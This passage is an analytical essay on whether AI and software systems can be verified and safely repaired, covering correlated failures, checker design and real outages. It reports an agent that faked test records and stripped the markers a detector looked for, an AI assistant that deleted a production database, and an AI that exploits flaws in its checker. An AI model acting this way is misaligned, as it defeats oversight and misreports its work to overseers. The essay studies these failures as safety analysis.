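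Hasan sensibly recommends that each output carry its own proof, and accepts that a verifier can check such proofs. But if the conclusion were right, it would also apply to a fixed system for checking those proofs. The theorem does not rule out guarantees for individual outputs, or a method that works for every output under a simple policy.

### Computability and systems that keep changing

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) relies on Rice's theorem and related results, and correctly states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe. A theorem by the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot extends the problem to finite worlds, since no algorithm can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure. But Gumbau Mezquita concedes that an exhaustive search can determine whether one fixed,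 finite system is safe, though in the worst case the search would take far too long.

Gumbau Mezquita then considers systems that modify themselves by a rule that turns each program into its successor. Gumbau Mezquita proves that if the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and certain other assumptions hold, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the change preserves its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if we know a program is safe now, no algorithm can tell whether it will be safe after the next change, and that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting certification.

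The paper's own example contradicts this. In it, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the rule turns each program into one that answers at most one input. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so if we know that a program is safe now, we can predict without any calculation that its successor will not be. The hard part is finding out whether the program is safe in the first place, which the conclusion assumes we already know.

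Lasting guarantees are also possible for systems that keep changing. If a verified interface blocks commands to delete a database, one proof covers all future versions of the AI, as long as the AI cannot rewrite the interface. The theorem doesn't apply because no change the AI can make would let such a command through. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that restricting the permitted changes can avoid the theorem, but that it also reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement.

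The paper also argues that any practical verifier can examine only finitely many cases, so an AI could behave well in all of those and badly in others. This is a problem for tests that observe only what a program does. But a verifier can also read the program's code, and a short proof can then cover infinitely many inputs, as the proof about the midpoint of two numbers did.

Gumbau Mezquita makes a similar argument against using one AI to supervise another. According to the paper, an adequate supervisor has to be as general as the AI it supervises, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. This is close to Yampolskiy's objection that every checker needs another checker. The argument may well apply to a supervisor that has to understand everything the AI does. But if the AI has to supply proofs, the supervisor only needs to check them, which a program of a few hundred lines can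 do. Such a checker doesn't have to modify itself, so the theorem about self-modifying systems doesn't apply to it. If it contains a fault, however, something else has to repair it.

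## Whether the repairer fails together with what it repairs

A second program can repair a faulty checker only if the second program does not have the same fault. Engineers use the term common-cause failure for several components failing together because of a shared cause. Systems that repair themselves are especially prone to this, since the repairer often runs on the same hardware as the rest of the system and comes from the same designers. In an AI system, the repairer may even be the same model as the one it repairs. Different programs make many of the same mistakes, as do different AI models, though a sufficiently simple checker can avoid much of the problem.

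### How a shared cause limits redundancy

Two components that each fail once in 1,000 uses fail together once in a million uses only if their failures are independent. Every calculation in which redundancy makes failure rare multiplies the components' failure probabilities this way.

Suppose three copies vote and each errs 1% of the time, but a tenth of those errors have a cause that affects all three. All three copies are then wrong on 0.1% of inputs, and voting cannot help. The other errors, about 0.9% per copy, produce a wrong majority on roughly 3 × 0.009² ≈ 0.024% of inputs, which brings the total to about 0.12%. Adding more copies can remove the 0.024% but not the 0.1%.

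| Copies | Wrong majority if all errors are independent | Wrong majority if a tenth of errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.100% |

If each copy errs with probability p and all the copies share a fraction β of their errors, voting cannot bring the error rate below βp, however many copies there are. Here β is a tenth, so voting can reduce the error rate at most tenfold.

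The important figure for a repairer is how often it misses the errors made by the particular system it repairs. Suppose an AI gives one wrong answer in 1,000 and a reviewer overlooks one wrong answer in 1,000. If these failures are independent, one answer in a million stays wrong. But if 5% of the AI's errors come from a misconception that the reviewer shares, the reviewer will miss all of those, and about one answer in 20,000 will stay wrong, which is fifty times as many.

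### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Identical copies of a program fail on the same inputs, so some engineers use N-version programming, in which separate teams write different programs from one specification and the programs vote. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently.

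Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. In 1984 Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

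Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, but the result was far beyond that threshold, at about 100 standard deviations from the prediction.

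Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The shared mistakes affected programs from both universities, so having the same teacher cannot explain them.

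*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a more general explanation. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone, so programs can tend to fail together even if their programmers have never met. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random tenth of the hard ones and on no others. Each program then fails on one in 1,000 inputs. If their failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would fail together on one in a million. Instead, they fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

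Knight and Leveson studied a single problem, and the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. It used 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, when 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many programs had the same fault in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They used the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can often enclose them.

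Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of the average of 387, and a single bad program is easy to outvote. The other groups failed on about 416 inputs on average, and none failed on more than 419. So in most cases, voting either removed the shared fault completely or had almost no effect on it.

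A broader test suggests that voting among AI-written programs yields less than half the gain in reliability expected if the programs failed independently. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve language models solve 224 programming problems. Votes among three programs achieved 43% of that gain, and votes among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure was below 30%.

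### Why tests cannot confirm independence

These experiments could detect shared failures because the programs failed fairly often. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) argues that no experiment can establish that programs fail independently in systems that must hardly ever fail.

Suppose each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours. If three versions fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. But suppose shared faults make two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years covers only 876,000 hours, so it has a 92% chance of ending without a joint failure. The testers would probably conclude that the versions fail independently, and would then overestimate the reliability of the system by a factor of more than 300.

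To rule out joint failures at the required rate, testers would have to run the whole system for about as long as if it had no redundancy. Butler and Finelli therefore concluded that testing can reveal dependence in fairly unreliable programs but cannot show independence in extremely reliable ones. They saw one possible solution, which was to find a formula for the system's reliability that uses only quantities people can measure with moderate testing.

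### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models learn from overlapping data, so they may share misconceptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

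Some of this agreement may not reflect shared misconceptions. If the answer key is wrong, for instance, good models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. Some wrong options are also plausible enough that any model might choose them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for such options by comparing each pair of models with the other 36 they studied. They still found more agreement on wrong answers than chance would produce.

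They also found a way to choose better pairs of models. They measured how similar two models' writing was by how much space a compression program could save by storing their texts together. The most dissimilar pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar ones. This measure is a more useful guide than the companies' names, although even the dissimilar pairs were not independent.

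Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but voting did not reveal which one. Models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

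The problem also affects forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging three forecasts with equally large errors reduces the typical error by only 8% if the errors have a correlation of 0.77, compared with 42% if they are independent.

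Ellen's critic wanted to divide an AI's resources among agents whose failures are largely uncorrelated. Copies of one language model would not meet that condition, and a mixture of today's models would meet it only partly.

### Models that review their own work

A model that repairs its own output is even more closely tied to what it repairs. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often leave a mistake in their own answer but correct the same mistake in someone else's. The average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5%. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), the figure comes from 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, so it may not apply to the strongest current models. Since these models could correct the mistakes in someone else's answer, giving the work to a fresh copy of the model might already help.

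A different model may help further. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by fresh copies of that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The study is also small, and its single author did not have the original outputs of the Claude reviews.

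Finding more errors doesn't always improve the result. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), self-review caught more errors than review by a model from another family, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers. Self-review made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for the outside reviewer, and only the outside reviewer improved accuracy significantly.

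Models may also judge their own work too leniently. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether answers met criteria that a program could check. Some models were over 50% more likely to pass a failing answer if it was their own. Panels of models from different families reduced this bias but did not eliminate it.

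Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, doubt that favouritism is the main reason judges seem to prefer their own answers. They repeated earlier experiments in which a judge had preferred its own wrong answer to a better one, but replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge often still preferred the wrong answer. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference came from judges being unsure about questions they could not answer correctly.

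A system that repairs itself leaves the error in place under either explanation, but the remedies differ. Hiding who wrote an answer might cure favouritism, but it would not help if the judge lacks the knowledge to identify the right answer. In that case, the system needs a reviewer with different knowledge.

### Chips that corrupt results without warning

A repairer can also fail together with the rest of the system because both run on the same faulty chip. Sometimes a chip produces a wrong result and the program finishes without any sign of trouble, which computer scientists call silent data corruption. If the same chip also runs the check, it may corrupt the check too.

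Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about one in every 1,000 chips in Google's data centres causes such errors, so a cluster of 10,000 chips would contain about ten. In tests of known defective processors, the median rate was one wrong output in about 1,200 hours. Because a defective chip errs repeatedly, repeating a calculation on it is a much weaker check than repeating it on another chip.

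Meta (2025) also reports roughly one such fault per thousand devices. During training, machines constantly exchange results, so one chip's errors can spread to the entire model while training appears normal. Restoring a saved state does not solve the problem if the faulty chip is still in use, because that chip will corrupt the new run too.

Defective chips are hard to find. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective chips from the Chinese company ByteDance and found that many failed only on particular data. Standard tests missed more than 60% of defective devices. The researchers therefore built a system that repeats the exact calculation in which something went wrong, and it dealt with 40 incidents at ByteDance.

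The best protection is to run the check on a different chip. If one chip in 1,000 is defective and the defects are independent, the chance that both are defective is one in a million. Meta describes a version in which other machines repeat randomly chosen training steps, and training stops if the results differ. But chips of the same design may share a weakness, and a software fault would be present on any chip that ran the same software.

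### A checker simple enough to be perfect

Engineers have long responded to common causes of failure by making a system's parts as different as possible. Littlewood and Rushby note that Airbus uses diverse software in its flight controls, apparently without a critical failure in any system built this way. This record is encouraging, but it doesn't establish a failure rate for a new system, and nobody can calculate one by multiplying the failure rates of the parts.

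Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two different probabilities instead. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. The backup is much simpler and does not rely on software, so its design might be free of faults.

Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails when the plant needs it, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, which is one minus its probability of perfection. The argument then has three steps:

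1. The plant is in danger only if A and B fail on the same occasion. If B is perfect this never happens, so A must fail and B must be imperfect.
2. Whether B is perfect was settled when its designers finished it. It does not depend on which emergency occurs today, or on whether A copes with it. For known values of p_A and p_B, the chance that A fails and B is imperfect is therefore p_A × p_B.
3. An imperfect B might still work on this occasion. The most cautious assumption is that it fails whenever A does.

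It follows that

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B.

If p_A and p_B are both one in 1,000, the chance that the system fails in a given emergency is at most one in a million. Failure probabilities usually can't be multiplied this way, because hard inputs make two components more likely to fail on the same occasion. Multiplying works here because p_B is the probability that B is imperfect at all, which doesn't vary from one occasion to the next. The bound also largely provides what Butler and Finelli were looking for. About 3,000 tests without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that p_A is below one in 1,000. Evidence about p_B has to come mainly from proof and analysis, which are much easier for a small device.

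Some dependence remains, because nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, point out that a failure of A may suggest that the task is harder than people thought, which makes B less likely to be perfect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the task is hard. If it is, p_A and p_B are both 1%, and otherwise both are zero. Each averages one in 1,000, but their product averages one in 100,000, ten times the figure in the previous example. Assessors can allow for this by making more cautious assumptions, but this weakens the guarantee.

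The bound covers only the two systems themselves. If A and B read the same broken sensor, both may fail even if B's design is perfect. B may also protect the wrong thing if its designers have misunderstood what is dangerous. Because either system can shut down the plant, adding B can cause more unnecessary shutdowns.

### When the bound helps with AI

The method suits an AI if there is a safe state and a simple device can detect when to enter it. For example, a factory robot can stop moving, and a small circuit can cut its power whenever a person steps through a light barrier. The AI that plans the robot's movements could be very complicated, and could even rewrite itself, as long as it cannot alter the circuit. A program that blocks unapproved commands to delete a database is similar, because leaving the data alone is usually safe.

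A gate can check each patch before it is installed. If the gate rejects a patch, the old version keeps running, which is safe unless that version has a dangerous fault. A gate that only has to check proofs supplied by the AI can be small enough to have a reasonable chance of being perfect.

The method does not suit an aircraft that has to keep flying, unless a simple backup can take over and land it. It also does not suit an AI that gives medical or political advice. Refusing to answer might often be safe, but no simple device can tell which answers are wrong. A second language model could look for errors, but it would almost certainly be imperfect too. If p_B is one, the bound is p_A, the same as for the AI alone. The second model may catch many errors in practice, but people would have to measure how many, which they could not do for very rare failures.

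An AI that looks for weaknesses in its checker might misbehave only after finding a fault it could exploit. A's failures would then depend on B's imperfection, whereas emergencies at a reactor do not depend on whether the backup has a fault. Multiplying the probabilities would no longer be valid. If the AI misbehaved exactly when the checker was imperfect, p_A and p_B could both be one in 1,000, and the chance that both failed would also be one in 1,000, rather than the one in a million that multiplying would give.

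## Whether repairs remove more faults than they add

Even a repairer that is fully independent of the system it repairs can do more harm than good, because it may miss some faults and introduce others. Data on human programmers suggest that repairs remove far more faults than they add, but that the last few faults are extremely hard to find by waiting for failures. AI can find some of these by reading code, but it finds them faster than people can test the fixes. In several recent outages, a fix or an automatic recovery system made matters worse.

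### Coverage

Coverage is the probability that a system detects a triggered fault and handles it correctly before it causes a failure. If events trigger faults at a rate λ and coverage is c, the system fails at a rate of

(1 - c)λ.

If something triggers a fault once a day and coverage is 99.9%, the system fails once every 1,000 days on average. Its chance of running for ten years without a failure is exp(-3.65), or about 2.6%.

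| Coverage | Average time between failures | Chance of ten years without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 days | Practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 days | 2.6% |
| 99.99% | 27 years | 69% |
| 99.999% | 274 years | 96% |

Engineers can estimate coverage by planting faults and counting how many the system mishandles. If it handles about 3,000 planted faults without a miss, they can be 95% confident that coverage is at least 99.9%. The same confidence in 99.999% coverage takes about 300,000 faults. This is much quicker than waiting for faults to turn up, but it works only if the planted faults resemble the real ones. They may not, because a designer who thinks of a fault to plant has probably also thought about how to handle it.

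A repairer can also damage a healthy system, for example by restarting a server that only looked broken. If such interventions cause failures at a rate μ, the total failure rate is (1 - c)λ + μ, so self-repair helps only if μ is smaller than cλ. In the example with 99.9% coverage, one harmful intervention every 500 days would triple the number of failures.

### Faults that repairs introduce

Now suppose that each repair removes one fault but adds r new ones on average. Removing 100 faults then leaves 100r new ones, repairing those leaves 100r², and so on. The expected number of repairs is

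100(1 + r + r² + ...) = 100/(1 - r).

This comes to 125 repairs if r is 0.2 and 1,000 if r is 0.9. If r is 1, the number of repairs has no limit, because each round adds as many faults as it removes.

Human programmers seem to add far fewer than one new fault per repair. Jones, in *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods*, puts the US average around 2012 at 5.00 defects per function point, a unit of program size based on what the program does for its users. Bad fixes accounted for 0.40 of these. If programmers fixed every defect, each repair would add an average of 0.08 faults, and it would take about 109 repairs to remove 100 original faults and the faults added along the way. Zeller, in *Learning from Mistakes*, cites a 2004 finding by Purushothaman and Perry that 4% of one-line changes introduced new errors. Both figures leave out errors that nobody had found yet, so the true rates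 are probably higher.

A low r clears the faults only if nothing else adds new ones. Zeller also cites data on two large open-source projects, Eclipse and Mozilla, in which only 30–40% of changes were fixes. Suppose new features add ten faults a month, and programmers repair a tenth of the existing faults each month with r = 0.2. The number of faults settles at 125, because the 12.5 faults repaired each month are then replaced by 2.5 from the repairs and ten from the features. An AI that keeps modifying itself to become more capable is in the same position, even if it is excellent at repairing faults.

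### Debugging that waits for failures

The number of faults in a system is a poor guide to how often it fails, because some faults cause failures every minute and others hardly ever do. Butler and Finelli examined data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who ran programs until they failed, removed the bug responsible and ran them again. One program still failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair, but on only 0.08% after the sixth.

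Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to these figures in which each repair divides the failure probability by about four. For flight control, they required a failure probability of no more than one in a billion over ten hours. At ten inputs per second, that allows fewer than three failures in 10^15 inputs. The program would reach that rate after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 10^14 inputs, so testers would need about 340,000 years to find it. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

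Even this trend looks optimistic. The third repair made failures 41 times rarer, but the next three made them only about 1.5 times rarer per repair, on average. If that slower pace continued, the program would need about 65 more repairs instead of 17.

In 1984 the IBM researcher Edward Adams analysed the fault records of IBM's mainframe software and found that about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Most of the benefit of repair came from removing a few frequent faults early, and fixes could introduce design errors of their own. Adams therefore thought that, for code already used for hundreds of months, a typical user should mostly wait for a defect to cause trouble before installing the fix.

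A rough calculation supports that advice. Suppose a fault would make a machine fail once in 5,000 years, and the repair has a 4% chance of introducing a fault that makes it fail once a year. Until someone removes the new fault, the repair prevents 0.0002 failures a year and adds 0.04 on average, which is 200 times as many. With a million machines, though, if the repair did introduce a fault, users would run into it within about half a minute, and the programmers could withdraw the repair. Unless repaired, the old fault would go on causing 200 failures a year. Popular AI services are much closer to the case with a million machines.

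Adams's data also suggest that debugging makes programs reliable only slowly. After t tests, the chance that the next one fails is roughly k/t, where k is a constant. Any one fault becomes exponentially less likely to survive as testing continues, but rarer faults make up a growing share of those that remain. If the risk never fell faster than this, another failure would be certain eventually. A program has finitely many faults, so the pattern must end, though perhaps not while anyone still uses the program.

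### Repairers that read code

These figures are about people who find a fault because it has caused a failure. An AI that reads code doesn't have to wait for the failure. It can read a line that goes wrong only on 29 February 2104 as quickly as any other line, so Butler and Finelli's figure of 340,000 years does not apply to faults found this way.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested automated repair in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Systems built by seven teams searched large open-source programs for security flaws and wrote patches without human help. Together they found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied patches for 11.

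By late 2026, companies were finding flaws this way on a much larger scale. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) says Bank of America had 3,000 employees working on flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed, and hired 1,000 contractors to help. Adams's advice to leave rare faults alone is now dangerous for security flaws, because attackers with similar AI can find a rare fault and trigger it deliberately.

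Comparing what two readers find gives an estimate of how many faults are left, which one reader's count can't show. Suppose one finds 80 faults, the other finds 75, and 60 of these are the same. The second reader has found three-quarters of the first one's faults. If it also found three-quarters of all the faults, there are 100 in total, and the two readers have missed 5. This assumes that the readers find faults independently. Two AI models with the same blind spots would overlap more, and the estimate would be too low.

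Reading the code also cannot show that the repaired program fails less than once in a billion hours. Showing that still requires a proof or an impractically long test.

### Patches that pass the tests

An AI's fix may pass every available test and still be wrong. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives AI systems real bug reports from open-source Python projects and counts a patch as correct if it passes certain tests. In 2025, Wang, Pradel and Liu checked such patches more thoroughly in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* They found that 7.8% of the accepted patches failed other tests written by the projects' developers. They also found that 29.6% behaved differently from the developers' fix, and judged over a quarter of those to be certainly wrong. Overall, the published success rates were about six percentage points too high.

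METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked maintainers of some of these projects to review AI patches. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reported that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed the tests. Some of their reasons concerned code quality, so many of the rejected patches might have worked. The patches also came from models released by late 2025, and newer models are considerably better.

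If an attempted repair removes the fault with probability s and adds r new faults on average, the number of faults tends to fall only if s is greater than r. Reducing the number by 100 then takes about 100/(s - r) attempts, or 125 if s = 0.9 and r = 0.1. This assumes that people know when an attempt has failed and try again. If a wrong patch passes the tests, they will probably close the bug report without fixing the fault.

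Some companies already let AI install its own fixes. In October 2026, Replit, whose AI assistant had earlier deleted a production database, launched an agent that monitors customers' apps. According to *Replit Monitoring Agent* (Cortright, 2026), the agent investigates an alert, writes a fix and validates it. If the app's owner has turned on automatic publishing, the agent then publishes the fix and reports what it changed. The announcement gives no figures on how many fixes are wrong. For a small business with no engineer on call, even a fairly unreliable agent might be better than an app that stays down all night, provided the agent cannot destroy data.

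### Agents that rewrite themselves

The best-known experiment on self-rewriting agents is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025. It starts with a simple coding agent that uses a language model. In each round, an agent from a growing archive examines a record of its failures and proposes a change to its code. The system then builds the new version and tests it on programming tasks. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive and can become the starting point for later versions.

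After 80 rounds of self-modification, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks in the test, up from 20% at the start, but still failed the other half. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model never changed, so the gains came from the code around it, such as better tools for viewing and editing files.

Bad changes did little damage in this experiment, because the agents ran in isolation and every earlier version stayed in the archive. In a deployed system, a bad version might delete data before anyone compared its score with the previous version's.

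The experiment also produced a repair that removed the evidence of the fault. Some agents falsely claimed to have run tests and even wrote false records of the results. The researchers asked the system to correct this and scored each version with a detector that looked for special markers in the agent's output. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although its instructions forbade this. Zhang and colleagues noticed because they could inspect the history of changes. The problem here was that the score measured the wrong thing, not the theoretical limits on gates.

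### Automatic recovery at AWS

Large computing services have used automatic repair for years, and their outages show how it can fail. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, describes an October 2025 outage in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Many AWS services depend on the database DynamoDB, which other programs find through DNS, the directory that translates names into network addresses. One program planned which addresses DNS should list, and another, the Enactor, carried out the plans. Three copies of the Enactor ran in separate locations so that the work could continue if one failed.

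On the night of October 19, two of the copies got in each other's way:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Another Enactor applied a much newer plan.
3. The slow one finally applied its old plan over the new one, since it had made its check only at the start.
4. The fast one's clean-up routine deleted the old plan because it was out of date. This removed every address for the database in that region.

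The deletion left every Enactor unable to apply any plan, so people had to repair the system by hand. Redundancy protected the system against the loss of one Enactor, but it also made this fault possible, because a single Enactor would have had no other to conflict with.

AWS restored the addresses after about two and a half hours, but other parts of the service could not handle the recovery. One system had to reconnect to a huge number of servers at once, and its attempts took so long that they expired and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually reduced the incoming work and restarted some of the machines.

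Later that morning, automatic health checks began testing new servers before their network connections were ready. The checks repeatedly took working equipment out of service and put it back. Connection errors stopped only after engineers disabled the automatic failover. In terms of the earlier formula, μ had become larger than cλ, and the service worked better without that part of its self-repair.

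The episode lasted about 14 and a half hours. AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault, and planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once. The system that failed was conventional automation rather than AI. A more capable repair system might have recognised the empty record, but it would also have needed permission to override the safeguards that were blocking new plans.

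### A faulty fix at Microsoft

On November 12, 2026, Microsoft's email and office services failed around the world because of an earlier repair. Exame's *Por que o Outlook caiu?* (2026) quotes Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, as saying that the defect "was the result of a fix" for the servers that pass connections to these services. Microsoft began installing the fix in stages in July and saw no problems for more than three months. But under heavy load, tasks inside a server could queue for the same resource until the server stopped responding. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but the load tests had mostly used older ones.

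Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that together exposed the defect: some servers were out of use for maintenance, traffic from the Teams app had moved to the servers that handled email, and North American demand was at its peak. The service could normally have coped with all three at once. Three months without a failure were therefore good evidence only about days when these conditions did not coincide.

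Automatic recovery then spread the failure by sending each unresponsive server's connections to the others. Losing 14% of the servers raises the load on each remaining one by about 16%, and losing half doubles it. More than 80% of the servers became unresponsive in less than two hours, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. Restored servers immediately received more waiting traffic than they could handle.

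Returning to a saved state is usually one of the safer repairs, but Microsoft's tools for quickly undoing a change were of little use in its global outage because the change was months old. Engineers had to build a new update that restored the previous code. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* describes the five steps, including two restarts, that each server then had to go through. Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages, so the failure was recoverable. It also ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools.

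### The dispute over the November outages

Within about a week, flights stopped across the United States, customers of several large banks had trouble with their accounts, and an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down. Some people blamed patches meant to fix flaws that AI had found. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA and bank outages. According to Stanciuc, three unnamed sources told the *Washington Sun* that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told Congress much the same.

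There is little public evidence that patches for flaws found by AI caused the outages. Crosscheck's fact-check *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) rated two of the claims unproven and a third misleading, and noted that explanations from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan and the NSA contradict the unnamed sources. The head of the FAA later said that a badly installed router and a flaw in a fibre-optic line stopped the flights, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). A fix did cause Microsoft's outage, but the company's account doesn't connect that fix with flaws found by AI. The patches may have played a part in the outages at the banks and the NSA, but that claim relies on second-hand accounts.

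More patches would nevertheless probably cause more outages. If each patch has a one in 10,000 chance of disrupting a company that installs it, a company that installs 170 patches in a month has a 1.7% chance of a disruption that month, and one that installs 1,400 has a 13% chance. The risk per patch may also rise, because staff have less time to test each one.

Experts Forlini interviewed disagreed about whether this is a failure. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, called it a failure of implementation, because an AI can find a flaw without knowing what else will break when someone fixes it, and the person who approves the patch often doesn't know either. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance saw it as a necessary phase. He compared it to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse, and hoped that the number of flaws would peak and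 then fall. In the model above, the number will fall as long as repairs remove more faults than repairs and new software together add.

Whether a company should test a security patch before installing it depends on how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw in the meantime. Suppose a patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage if installed at once, and a week of testing would cut this to 0.1%. If attackers have a 0.1% chance per day of exploiting the flaw, waiting brings the total risk to about 0.8%, so testing first is safer. At 0.2% per day, the total is about 1.5%, and installing the patch untested is safer. AI makes waiting riskier when it helps attackers, but it could also make testing faster, which would reduce the need to choose between testing a patch and installing it quickly.

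### Claude on call

Anthropic has tried using Claude to repair the service that runs Claude. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk published in August 2026, Anthropic reliability engineer Alex Palcuie says the answer is no, though he thinks that could change. He finds Claude superhuman at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve, he asked it about a burst of server errors. Claude traced them to requests that each contained exactly 22 images, found about 200 accounts sending such requests, then found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same way and concluded it was fraud. Palcuie says he would have reported an ordinary bug and missed the fraud.

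Claude was much worse at telling causes from effects. The servers keep the intermediate results of processing a prompt in a cache to avoid repeating work. When the cache breaks, they have to process many prompts again, so the number of requests seems to double just as errors appear. Claude repeatedly concluded that demand had risen and recommended more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. A written note about the problem helps in this case, but he says Claude will still confuse correlation with causation in others.

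Coverage requires every step to go right. If a repairer notices 99% of problems, correctly diagnoses 95% of those and chooses a good remedy for 95% of the ones it has diagnosed, its coverage is only

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 89%.

Better detection could raise the overall success rate by at most one percentage point, so better diagnosis and remedies would help far more. These percentages are illustrative because Palcuie gives no overall success rate. More capable models have also appeared since his talk.

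He also worries about the engineers who have to take over when Claude fails. They learn from incidents, so if AI handles all the easy ones, junior staff may be unprepared for a hard one. His job includes repairing Claude during outages, when the usual AI help may be unavailable. Cheaper programming might also lead people to write much more software, which could fail in more complicated ways.

### Failures that nobody notices

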